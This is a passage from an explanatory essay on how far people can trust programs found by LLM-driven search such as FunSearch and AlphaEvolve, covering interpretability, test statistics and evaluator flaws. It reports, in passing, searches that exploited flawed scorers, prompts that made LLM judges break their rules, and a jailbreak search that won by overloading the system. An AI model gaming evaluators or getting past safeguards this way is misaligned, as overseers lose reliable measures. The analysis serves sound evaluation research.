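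From this they described what c14 does in practice. It uses a perfect fit if there is one. Otherwise, it applies worst fit to bins that would have more than about 20 units left, and if there are none, it opens a new bin. c12's strategy is nearly the same. Yet the only numbers in c14's formula are the exponents 2 and 3, and the threshold of 20 or 21 appears nowhere in the program, so reading any single line closely would not reveal it. Presumably the threshold results from how the subtraction works out on the mixtures of bins that usually occur.

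Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that the description is also only approximate. In the second ordering above, the bin with 90 units free would have had 40 left after taking the item, well over the threshold, but c14 opened a new bin anyway. They needed several rounds of experiments and report only the successful ones. They conclude that a complete black box would have required the same work.

They reached a similar verdict on a heuristic from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a later search system. Its priority function depends only on the item and the bin, without any neighbours:

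$$\frac{b}{(e^{b-s}+0.7)\,e^{b-s}} + \frac{s}{b}\sqrt{b-s} + (0.5 \text{ if } b > 4s)$$

A reader can plot this function, which makes it less opaque than c14, but Herrmann and Pallez still found it hard to explain, especially the extra 0.5 for bins with more than four times as much free space as the item needs. A comment in the program misleadingly describes this adjustment as a way to penalise large bins. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, so adding 0.5 favours large bins.

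### Two numbers instead of a formula

After seeing what the heuristics had in common, Herrmann and Pallez wrote their own rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b (b no longer means free space).

1. If some bin would have at most a units left, choose the one with the least left over.
2. Otherwise, consider only the bins that would have at least b units left, and choose among them by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
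3. If there are none, open a new bin.

On the data for which FunSearch had produced c12, the first-fit version with a = 5 and b = 24 beat c12 by 0.71% on average and best fit by 2.71%. On c14's data, the worst-fit version with a = 1 and b = 21 beat c14 by 0.12%, EoH by 0.15% and best fit by 3.39%. The margins over the evolved heuristics are small, but they are enough to show that c14 did not need to be obscure. Choosing the two numbers and running all the experiments took a few minutes on a laptop.

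The rule is also easier to reason about. Herrmann and Pallez work out its worst case when all the items are smaller than b. The rule may stop filling each bin with b units still free, so it can need up to c/(c − b) times as many bins as the best packing, where c is the bin capacity. With a capacity of 150 and b = 24, that is about 19% more bins. It seems very hard to derive such a limit from c14's formula.

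Herrmann and Pallez replaced c14 with a program that does slightly better and that people can explain, but they did not explain c14 itself. For someone who only wants to pack bins, the replacement is at least as good as an explanation. But someone responsible for a system that already runs c14 would still not know exactly what it will do. Herrmann and Pallez also concede that it may have helped them to know in advance that something better than best fit existed. They knew this from FunSearch, although its code did not provide the explanation.

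### Did the language model make the code obscure?

FunSearch used the same language model and the same kind of search for c12 and c14, but c14 was the only one of the two that readers could not explain. So the opacity of that process alone cannot have made c14 hard to explain.

Herrmann and Pallez give another example, which involves no language model. In 2017, Carastan-Santos and De Camargo used simulations and machine learning to obtain a formula for deciding which computing task to run next. It multiplies the logarithm of one property of the task by the number of machines the task needs, then adds 870 times the logarithm of another property. Anyone can calculate the result, and the formula gives some intuition about which tasks go first. But the multiplier is 870, rather than 500 or 2,000, because that value fitted the simulations. The formula would be no clearer or more obscure if a language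 model had proposed it.

Genetic programming, which is much older than language models and breeds programs by random changes and recombination, has the same problem. *EvoSpeak* (2025) describes the scheduling rules that genetic programming produces as often complex and hard for practitioners to interpret. In one example, a rule divides an expression containing an exponential by another containing a logarithm. *EvoSpeak* uses a language model to translate such rules into plain language, so the model is meant to remove obscurity that the genetic search created.

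This suggests that such code is opaque more because it was optimised than because a language model wrote it. A search that keeps whatever scores best does not favour programs that anyone can explain. Pelleriti and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical problems and adjusted their numerical constants with an ordinary optimisation method. A language model chose which constants to vary and within what limits, but not their values. With only 24 trials per program, the method matched or beat the run's final result for 13 of 15 programs. So a numerical optimiser could produce much of the improvement that the later rounds produce, and its constants would be no better explained than the model's.

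They also repeated the exact prompts that had led to 36 breakthroughs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. The details of a winning program therefore depend a good deal on chance, and many of them may have no other explanation.

The language model may still affect how *often* a search produces obscure code. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kononova and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to write more complex code as a search went on, and that the extra complexity sometimes made the programs perform worse. Optimisation cannot easily account for complexity that lowers the score, so some of it probably comes from the models' own tendencies. On the other hand, Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a model trained on human code tends to write code with human traits, which traditional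 genetic programming does not. FunSearch also favours shorter programs when it chooses which ones to show the model. Nobody has yet settled the question by comparing searches with and without a language model on the same problem, using the same evaluator and number of trials.

### When reading the code paid off

The best evidence for the FunSearch claim comes from mathematics. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each direction, no three of which lie on a line. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions increases. They can build large cap sets by combining smaller ones according to a pattern called an admissible set. FunSearch found a program that generates an admissible set with 12 coordinates, which raised the proven lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

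The researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the admissible set unchanged, so they restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. There are far fewer of these, which allowed FunSearch to handle many more coordinates, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The final set contains 237,984 vectors, but the program that generates it is only a few lines long. A symmetry would have been hard to spot in a list of that length. Reading the code produced a new idea that people could state without the code. Herrmann and Pallez looked for such an idea in c14 and did not find one.

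A second example is a heuristic produced by Google's AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch. It helps Borg, the company's scheduling system, decide which machine should run a job. If a machine runs out of memory while many of its processors are idle, or the other way round, the idle resources can't be used. According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, the heuristic recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded in this way. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement of the system, also titled *AlphaEvolve*, adds that the heuristic had been in use for over a year.

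The whole heuristic fits in one formula:

$$\text{score} = -\left(x + y + \frac{y}{x} + \frac{x}{y}\right)$$

where x is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and y is the share of its free memory. The two fractions at the end add up to 2 when x and y are equal, and to more when they differ. So the heuristic prefers machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate.

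Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so x and y are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 8 processors and 128 gigabytes free, so x is still 0.5 but y is 0.125, and the score is −4.875. The heuristic chooses the first machine. On the second, the job would have left 4 processors and 112 gigabytes free, and much of that memory might have been stranded.

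This explanation took a little algebra and no experiments, but it is not quite complete. The x and y at the start of the formula favour machines on which the job would take up little of the free space, which is the opposite of best fit's preference, and the formula alone does not show why that should help with Google's jobs. A reader also could not have predicted the figure of 0.7%, which came from measurements. The code could also confuse someone by calling x and y "residuals", which normally means what is left over. The heuristic might fail the standard of predicting an advantage over the previous rule, just as c14 does. But an engineer can predict which of two machines it will prefer and give a sensible reason for much of that preference, which matters more for maintaining a scheduler.

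Google says it chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, partly because the code is easier to interpret and debug. The code also performed better. The claim about debugging is the judgement of the people who run the scheduler, as Google has not published a comparison of how long engineers take to debug each kind of system. Misunderstanding the code is also less risky for them than for most users of generated code, because Borg first works out which machines can run a job and the heuristic only ranks those. A bad score can waste capacity, but it cannot put a job on a machine that is unable to run it.

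In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system's uses, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can check what a circuit computes against a specification even if they find its design counterintuitive. A packing heuristic has no comparable specification, because any placement that fits is allowed, so engineers have less to rely on when nobody can explain why it works.

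### Whether anyone has tested the readers

People who build these systems often read the resulting programs themselves and call them interpretable. Hennes and colleagues wanted to find out whether policies written as code were "demonstrably more interpretable" than neural networks. In their method, Code-Space Response Oracles, a language model writes programs that play against a growing collection of earlier programs. Its best program for repeated rock-paper-scissors played against entries from international competitions and would have placed between second and third in them.

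That program contains 32 predictors, each using a different method to predict the opponent's next move. They vote, with each vote weighted by the fifth power of the predictor's recent score. A predictor with twice the score of every other outvotes the remaining 31 combined, because its vote counts 32 times as much as each of theirs. The program also checks which predictor is currently the most successful and uses this to estimate how the opponent is probably making predictions. It then simulates the opponent's prediction of the program's next move and plays the corresponding counter-move.

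Every part of the program makes sense, and the general idea is easy to grasp. But predicting its next move would mean tracking 32 changing scores over as many as 1,000 rounds, which nobody can do without running the program. It is also far from obvious why the weights use the fifth power rather than the third. Hennes and colleagues say the fifth power lets the program commit quickly to a successful theory of its opponent, but the third power would also do this, only less sharply.

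Their poker program is a better example. It estimates how likely the opponent is to fold and how likely its own hand is to win, and it raises when the expected gain is high enough. The researchers used this to predict how it should treat two very simple opponents. It should bluff constantly against an opponent that always folds, because a raise would win the whole pot whatever cards the program holds. It should raise only with strong hands against one that never folds, because bluffing would be pointless. These predictions come with reasons, as interpretability requires. However, the researchers made them about their own system, and they do not report asking anyone else to predict what either program would do. The paper therefore makes a reasonable case that its policies are interpretable, but it does not demonstrate this by its own standard.

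Herrmann and Pallez did not test a group of readers either. Their verdict on c14 comes from two specialists who found it hard, though they were not judging their own system and they recorded where reading the code stopped helping them. *VRPAgent* (2025), which evolves heuristics for planning delivery routes, went slightly further by having three people with 8 to 18 years' experience of writing such heuristics assess the best programs. They rightly rated readability separately from whether anyone knows why the code works well. The paper warns that this was not a scientific study and says that it cannot fully explain how the code performs so well.

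In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers and researchers while they explored the results of an evolutionary search. All were proficient at reading code, and none had a stake in the programs. They consistently said that the code and the scores did not convey the strategy behind each program. They found the model's short descriptions of its changes more helpful, once they noticed them. But they were looking at 50 programs in a session of about an hour, so some of their difficulty must have come from the quantity. The comment in the EoH heuristic shows why someone should check such descriptions against the code.

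Testing human readers is slow and expensive. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper measure, the LINT score, which uses language models as the readers. One model, the explainer, reads a program and describes it in ordinary language. A second model, the verifier, rejects the description if it uses programming jargon. A third, the reconstructor, tries to write the program again from the description alone. The score for a set of n programs is

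$$\text{LINT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi} B(\pi, \pi')$$

where π is an original program, π′ is its reconstruction, and B measures how similarly the two behave, from 0 to 1. The reconstructor gets five attempts at each program, and the best one counts.

The researchers used GPT-4 for all three roles. It rebuilt ten ordinary programs for tasks such as sorting and calculating factorials, but it failed on ten deliberately obscure programs for the same tasks, all winners of a contest for unreadable code. The researchers also tested 20 computer-written policies for a strategy game. The reconstructions chose the same action as the originals about 94% of the time. Agreement fell to 87% when the researchers padded the policies with 10 useless lines, and to 73% with 23. A policy picked at random from the same set also agreed with the original 73% of the time, so the explanations of the most heavily padded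 policies were little better than a random pick.

So the score does respond to clutter and deliberate obscurity. But Bashir and colleagues point out that a model with more knowledge than the intended human readers will overrate a program, and a model unfamiliar with the programming language will underrate it. A newer model might also rebuild programs that GPT-4 could not, which would raise their scores although the programs had not changed. The researchers advise against using LINT as a training target, since models might learn to hide the program in the explanation. They still regard studies with human users as the gold standard.

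An explanation can also be good enough to rebuild a program without explaining why it works, a limitation that matters most for programs like c14. Someone could describe c14 in plain words: compute this score, reverse its sign unless the item fits exactly, subtract the score of the bin before, and choose the highest. A second model could probably rebuild c14 perfectly from that description, and the LINT score would be close to 1. But the description leaves out the threshold of about 20 units, and nobody who read it would learn why c14 packs bins so well.

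## What a passing test shows, and how search weakens it

Nobody can tell from c14's code why it packs bins so well, but we can run it and count the bins. Test results are most of the evidence we have about programs like this and about many others that nobody has time to read. The strength of that evidence depends on where the test inputs came from and how many other programs were run on the same tests.

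### One program and no search

Suppose someone writes a single program, runs it on N inputs, and never sees it fail. If the program fails on a fraction r of all inputs, it gets through one run with probability 1 − r and through N independent runs with probability (1 − r)^N. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-r)^N = 0.05$$

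Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

$$r \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the program's failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. This means that a program that failed more often than once in a thousand inputs would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 runs. The probability that the program is that reliable also depends on how likely it was to be that reliable before testing, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

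The rule assumes that the tester draws the inputs independently from the same mix that the program will meet in use. In the invented Snake search, the evaluator plays each program on fifty fixed boards, and a program that survives all fifty has a failure-rate bound of 6%. Playing each board sixty times makes 3,000 runs but doesn't lower the bound to 0.1%, because a program with no randomness plays every repeat identically. If the real boards have walls in the middle and the test boards don't, the fifty games put no bound on how often the snake will hit those walls.

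Even perfectly representative inputs tend to miss rare faults. If a fault appears on one input in a billion, 3,000 test runs have about three chances in a million of finding it, yet a service that handles a billion requests a day will hit it about once a day. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability needed in systems such as aircraft controls, where the target may be less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/N rule, showing that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand. The 3/N bound also gives no protection against an attacker who knows which input triggers the fault, since an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

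This arithmetic is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the program, and it also applies to a neural network. But code usually gives a tester more than a count of passes. A programmer can replay a failure exactly, with the same input and starting state, as often as needed to find the cause. Engineers can do this with a network too if they control the weights, the random numbers and the hardware, but someone who uses a model over the internet normally controls none of them. Programmers can also measure coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have executed, and find the lines that no test has run. In most networks nearly every weight takes part in nearly every run, so a list of the weights used in testing would reveal little.

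If a tester has a trusted reference program, perhaps a slow one, they can run it and the program being tested on a million random inputs and look for disagreements, without working out any correct answers by hand. This would also work for a network, but people mostly use networks for tasks that no trusted program performs, such as judging film reviews.

Tests with high coverage can still miss faults. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a task in which a program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One model's program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the standard tests, which contained only whole numbers, and failed a larger set that included decimals. Tests with whole numbers could execute every line of such a program without revealing the fault. Comparing it with a reference program on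 random decimals would have exposed the fault almost at once. Coverage would also count the ten redundant lines of c12, because the program executes them, although they never affect where an item goes.

### The first candidate that passes

A search changes what a pass is worth. Let p be the fraction of candidate programs that are right, and let q be the probability that a wrong one passes the tests anyway, which is a false pass. Suppose for simplicity that right programs always pass. Then in any large batch, a fraction p is right and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)q is wrong and passes. So the first program to pass is right with probability

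$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

If a test suite catches 95% of wrong programs, q is 0.05. When half of the candidates are correct, the first to pass is correct 95% of the time. When only one in a thousand is correct, the first to pass is correct 2% of the time. Among 100,000 such candidates, all 100 correct programs would pass, along with about 4,995 wrong ones. The same tests give weaker evidence in the second case because p, the share of candidates that are correct, is lower. Since p describes the generator, prior trust in the author matters again whenever the tests are inconclusive.

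Drawing more candidates does not help with this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the probability of ending up with a right answer when a system draws N independent candidates and chooses at random among those that pass. If right programs always pass, his formula becomes

$$S_N = \frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = p+(1-p)q$$

where s is the chance that a single candidate passes. The part in brackets is the chance that anything passes at all, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction in front is the same as before and does not contain N. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.05, the formula gives:

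| Candidates drawn | At least one is right | At least one passes | The chosen one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 40.7% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | nearly 100% | 2.0% |

With a thousand candidates, the pool probably contains a correct program, but the search still has only a 2% chance of choosing one. Better tests help far more. If only one incorrect program in 10,000 passes, the first program to pass is correct 91% of the time. If no incorrect program can pass, which is nearly the case with a proof checker, the first to pass is correct however rare correct programs are.

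### Experiments on resampling

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports a large gain from drawing many candidates when a model repairs real faults in public software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. A fault counted as repaired if any attempt passed the project's tests, so an incorrect repair that passed counted as a success.

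The same researchers also tried mathematical word problems, for which they had no automatic tests. As they increased the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored them, but the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

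To measure how often a passing program is wrong, researchers need a second, stricter set of tests that plays no part in the selection. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks for which other researchers had built much larger test suites. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on the larger suites. They counted programs that passed both sets of tests as correct, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

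Among programs that had passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For many of these models, a program that had passed was still less likely to be right than a single untested program from GPT-4o, then a leading model. No amount of resampling could close that gap. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, as one would expect if a high q was the cause.

They also worked out how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. A right program earned 1 point, a false pass lost a fixed number of points, and finding nothing earned 0. Computing time was not counted. When a false pass lost 4 points, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models compared. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. Each new attempt at a given task is as likely to be right as the last, but later attempts were less worthwhile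 overall because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where p was low and a pass was more likely to be false. At lower penalties, the best number varied a good deal between models, and the researchers could not explain why.

Iyengar confirmed the link between a model's ability and its false passes in October 2026, using the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and 80,403 programs for competition problems that he ran himself. He found that q, the share of *wrong* programs that pass, rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which falls with ability. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weaker model is right 10% of the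 time and the stronger one 90%. With Iyengar's two values of q, a passing program is right about 88% of the time if the weaker model wrote it, and about 97% if the stronger one did.

So a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder for the same tests to catch. q therefore depends on the model as well as the test suite, and anyone who switches to a new model has to measure it again. Iyengar found an exception for evaluators that give a score, which, unlike pass-or-fail tests, have a threshold to adjust. With 16 of 19 scoring models, a larger model's wrong mathematical answers passed a fixed threshold more often than a smaller model's. When he set a separate threshold for each answering model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared.

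Language models have improved much since 2024, and for routine tasks p is now often high enough that a modest test suite is good evidence. Evolutionary searches are different because people use them where good programs are rare. FunSearch drew about a million samples to find its bin-packing rules.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Most evolutionary searches rank programs by score instead of just passing or failing them, which introduces another error. Each program's score is its true quality plus some luck, because the test inputs happen to suit some programs better than others. If a search produces 1,000 equally good programs and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps the luckiest one. If the luck is normally distributed and independent across programs, that program's score will exceed its true quality by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. The figure is 1.5 for the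 best of ten programs and 4.9 for the best of a million.

Suppose that all 1,000 are Snake programs that would average 11 pieces of food over a very large number of boards, and that an average over fifty boards has a standard deviation of 1. The winner will score about 14.2. On fifty new boards, it will most likely score around 11. Replaying the original boards won't reveal that the winner was lucky, because it will score 14.2 on them every time. Testing on more boards reduces the luck slowly, since halving it takes four times as many boards.

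Real searches are a little better than this, because programs that descend from one another share much of their luck, and when programs differ in quality, the winner is likely to be better than average as well as luckier. But a small gain may still be luck. In the invented Snake run, changing a constant from 0.5 to 0.82 raised the score from 11 to 11.4, and the loop kept the change without any evidence that it would help on other boards.

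*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in work at Google DeepMind. The researchers were building probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 probe designs and scored them on validation data. The error rate on that data dropped sharply early in the search. The researchers believe that much of this drop was luck, because a probe's performance depends partly on the random starting point of its training. The winning designs also beat the original on separate test data, but by less than on the validation data. The researchers reduced the effect of luck by training each design several times from different random starting points.

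The search still found a better probe design. On the test data, the weighted error fell from 3.53% for the type of probe the search started from to 2.53% for the final design. So a score can be inflated even when the improvement is real, and the score alone doesn't show how large that improvement is.

### A good score on the wrong inputs

A program can also have a fair score that holds up on new inputs of the same kind, and still do badly on inputs of a different kind. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested this for bin packing. It compared five heuristics that language models had helped to evolve, three from FunSearch and two from the work on Evolution of Heuristics, with five that people had designed, including first fit, best fit and worst fit. All ten were run on 6,064 sequences of items from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million and sequence lengths from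 a few dozen items to a million. The work on Evolution of Heuristics had tested its heuristics on 30 sequences, with all item sizes drawn from a single Weibull distribution.

Best fit, which is older than any language model, came first overall. It used the fewest bins on average on 10 of the 12 datasets. c12 came second. c14 came last on every dataset, and on all but one of the 6,064 sequences some other heuristic used fewer bins. Two columns show how much its performance depends on the inputs:

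| Heuristic | Excess bins, 5,000 items of the kind c14 evolved on | Average excess over the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 4.14% | 5.85% |
| c14 | 0.69% | 113.21% |

An excess of 113% means that c14 used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. Its advantage on the kind of data used in the search was real, since it held up on new sequences. But it did not carry over even to another dataset with sizes from a Weibull distribution. The 3/N rule likewise supports conclusions only about the mix of inputs tested.

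c12 also evolved on a narrow kind of data, so it may seem surprising that it did so much better. Its code suggests a reason. In a bin with a capacity of many thousands, almost any item leaves more than 21 units free, so c12 gives nearly every bin the same score and chooses the first in the list. It has in effect become first fit, which is a sensible rule almost anywhere. A careful reader could have predicted this, whereas c14's formula gives little warning of how badly it fails.

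Constants that suited the training data were apparently not the main cause of c14's failure. Sim and colleagues re-tuned its exponents with a standard optimisation tool, and its average excess improved by less than 1%. Re-tuning c12 the same way made it worse, even on the kind of data it came from. On the dataset with the longest sequences of that kind, its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%. Sim and colleagues tuned on only five sequences, so the tool may have found constants that happened to work well on those five.

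Evolved heuristics can still be useful. A company whose items always follow one distribution may well want a heuristic specialised for it, and c14 is a very good one. Many of the 12 datasets also come from research on a different problem, in which the packer sees all the items in advance, so Sim and colleagues had to shuffle the items. The average over such a collection doesn't represent the work of any particular warehouse or data centre. But a company that installed c14 because of its published score would need to know that its own items resembled the training data and would continue to.

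### When the search finds a flaw in the evaluator

The evaluators discussed so far have been limited but not mistaken. Others give high scores to programs that don't deserve them, and a search is very good at finding such flaws. Suppose one program in 10,000 exploits a flaw. Someone who tests one program will almost certainly miss it, but a search that tries 100,000 will find about ten that exploit it. If the flaw gives them higher scores than any program that doesn't exploit it can reach, one of them will win. The search then uses the winner as a parent, so more of the next candidates exploit the flaw, and q rises as the search goes on. This can happen without the model or the search intending to cheat.

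*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a report on using AlphaEvolve for 67 mathematical problems, describes several cases. In the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve had to propose a mathematical function, and the evaluator scored it by estimating areas under curves from a finite number of points. This works well for smooth functions, but AlphaEvolve eventually proposed very irregular ones for which the estimates were badly wrong, and these functions got impossibly high scores. A similar error can occur when an evaluator checks only a finite set of points to confirm that a function never falls below zero, since the function can dip below zero between them.

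Evaluators that rely on language models can also fail. In two experiments, the evolving programs could ask cheap language models questions, and the models were supposed to follow fixed rules when answering. The search found wordings that made the models break the rules, and programs that used these wordings scored better than honest attempts at the task. In one of the experiments, the researchers restricted the answers to yes or no, which stopped the models from revealing the solution, but many of their answers were still wrong.

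Kramár and colleagues had a comparable problem in a separate search for prompts that would get past a model's safeguards. Their evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and some early runs exploited this by overloading the system so that it did not respond. The researchers changed the rule to count a missing response as a failure, and they report that such surprises were common.

An impossible score or a crashed server attracts attention, but a flaw that adds 2% to a score looks just like progress. So does a program that has stored good moves for the evaluator's fifty boards. Published cases therefore probably underrepresent the flaws that are hardest to see.

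Sometimes the evaluator accurately measures something other than what people want. Georgiev and colleagues tried a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on a square grid so that exactly one square in every row and column stays uncovered, using as few tiles as possible. They told AlphaEvolve to write a program that worked for grids of any size, but they scored it only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 16 or 25. It found programs that were optimal for every perfect square, but the one whose results they plotted for all sizes was optimal for only some of the others. Because the search favors programs that score well, the evaluator is often a better guide than the prompt to what an evolved program is likely to do.

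### What further tests can repair

After a search finishes, people can retest the program it selected. How much this helps depends on how the new tests differ from the old ones.

*Fresh tests of the same kind* correct the inflated score. The winner's luck on the old inputs does not carry over to new ones, so its score on fifty new boards is a fair estimate of how it plays on boards of that sort. The 3/N rule also applies again, as it would for a single, unselected program. But this works only if people use the new boards once. If they rerun the search because they dislike the result, then keep whichever program does best on the new boards, those boards have become part of the evaluator. Fresh tests of the same kind also do not remove a blind spot, so a million more lists of whole numbers would not have exposed the program that mishandled decimals.

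*Held-out conditions* are kinds of input that the search never used for scoring. They can reveal a specialist such as c14, or a tiling program that works best on perfect squares. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, but tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. AlphaEvolve started from a type of probe that missed about 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in long ones. Its final design missed about 5% of attacks in long prompts, even though the search had used no long prompts. Held-out conditions can therefore reveal unexpected strength as well as weakness, but only in conditions that someone thinks to test.

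Testers can also use search to find difficult inputs. Sim and colleagues evolved sequences of items on which a chosen heuristic beat all the others, then checked how the others did. When a sequence favored another heuristic, best fit always came within 10% of the winner, but c14 came that close on only 6% of such sequences.

Checking results by a different method protects against flaws in the evaluator. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for arrangements of overlapping triangles with a small total area, they computed the areas with a geometry library and also estimated them by sampling a dense set of points. For a problem about polynomials, they used a coarse grid of points for speed during the search and a finer one afterwards. A program that exploits gaps in the coarse grid is unlikely to do equally well on the finer one. In 11 dimensions, they raised the record for how many equal spheres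 can touch a central one from 592 to 593. The computer had found only an approximate arrangement, but they used a mathematical argument that an exact one exists close by, so the result does not depend on the score.

The false-pass formula shows why the second check has to be independent of the first. If one program in a thousand is right and a test suite passes 5% of wrong programs, a program that passes has a 2% chance of being right. If a second suite has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first's, only 0.25% of wrong programs pass both, and a program that passes both has a 29% chance of being right. A third such suite raises that chance to 89%. But if all three suites miss the same faults, the chance stays at 2%.

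Tests written by the same model that wrote the program may well miss the same faults. Suppose a shop asks for a program that takes 10% off orders over £100, and the model misreads this as including orders of exactly £100. It writes a program that charges £90 for a £100 order and a test that expects that price, so the program passes. The program would also pass if the model generated 3,000 more orders and worked out their expected prices from the same misreading. The 3/N rule would then bound how often the program departs from that misreading, not how often it charges the wrong price. The shop's manager could expose the mistake by writing one test for a £100 order.

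Using a different model to write the tests should help, but probably less than one might hope. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematical problems that eight language models had judged. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking a majority vote of nine judgements instead of one raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra judgements did help on a set of hard science questions. Judging an answer differs from writing a test, however. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people to select programs, and left open what would happen if models wrote the tests. Still, Iyengar's results give a reason to measure how much two models' mistakes overlap before treating those mistakes as independent.

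Using separate people does not guarantee independent errors either. Butler and Finelli questioned the then-common assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, and argued that no feasible experiment could confirm it for very reliable software. Two careful programmers can make mistakes on the same difficult case or misread the same vague sentence in the same way. In the short Python tasks that Stroebl and colleagues used, the instructions often did not settle unusual cases, such as whether an empty list should produce an error or another empty list. Another test writer would also have had to guess, so someone has to ask the people who will use the program what it should do in such cases.

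## What readers miss in long generated programs

Reading a program can reveal faults that its tests missed, because a reader may notice an unusual case that the tester didn't think of. Anyone who sees a program convert every number in a list to a whole number will wonder about decimals, even if none of the tests contain any. The argument that a checked program needs no trusted author relies heavily on this kind of reading, but its examples were short. Language models now write programs that nobody reads from beginning to end, and the faults that survive in them are often in lines that look normal.

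### How much there is to read

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and added 1,009,272 lines to the project. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

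GitHub made a similar port of the software that runs its coding agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) puts the port at 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for others to review), according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). That averages about 6,250 lines per pull request.

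If a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour, GitHub's port takes 2,000 hours to read, about a year of full-time work, and Bun's takes about 2,500. That rate is an assumption, and the real one must vary a good deal with the code. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who reported spending a median of about three hours a week reviewing code. At that pace, one developer would need nearly 13 years to read GitHub's port. Fifty could do it in about 13 weeks, slightly less time than the port took, but only if they reviewed nothing else.

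People who read a port can at least compare it with the original. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project that started with no human-written code and contained about a million lines after five months. Three engineers directed the model, averaging 3.5 pull requests each per day. The roughly 1,500 pull requests averaged about 670 lines, so an engineer would have needed nearly six hours a day to read everything.

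### Finding seven faults out of ten

Even a reader with enough time will miss things. Suppose a program contains ten faults and a reader has a 70% chance of finding each one. On average the reader finds seven, which sounds respectable. But if finding one fault makes no difference to the chance of finding another, the chance of finding all ten is

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$$

or about 3%. More readers would help a great deal if their misses were unrelated to each other. Two such readers would both miss a given fault 9% of the time, and between them they would find all ten 39% of the time. Four readers would manage it 92% of the time.

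A detection rate of 70% can also arise when seven of ten faults are obvious to everyone and recognising the other three takes knowledge that none of the readers have. In that case, a hundred readers would find no more faults than one would. To know whether another reader would help, we need to know why the first one missed something.

### Why careful readers overlook faults

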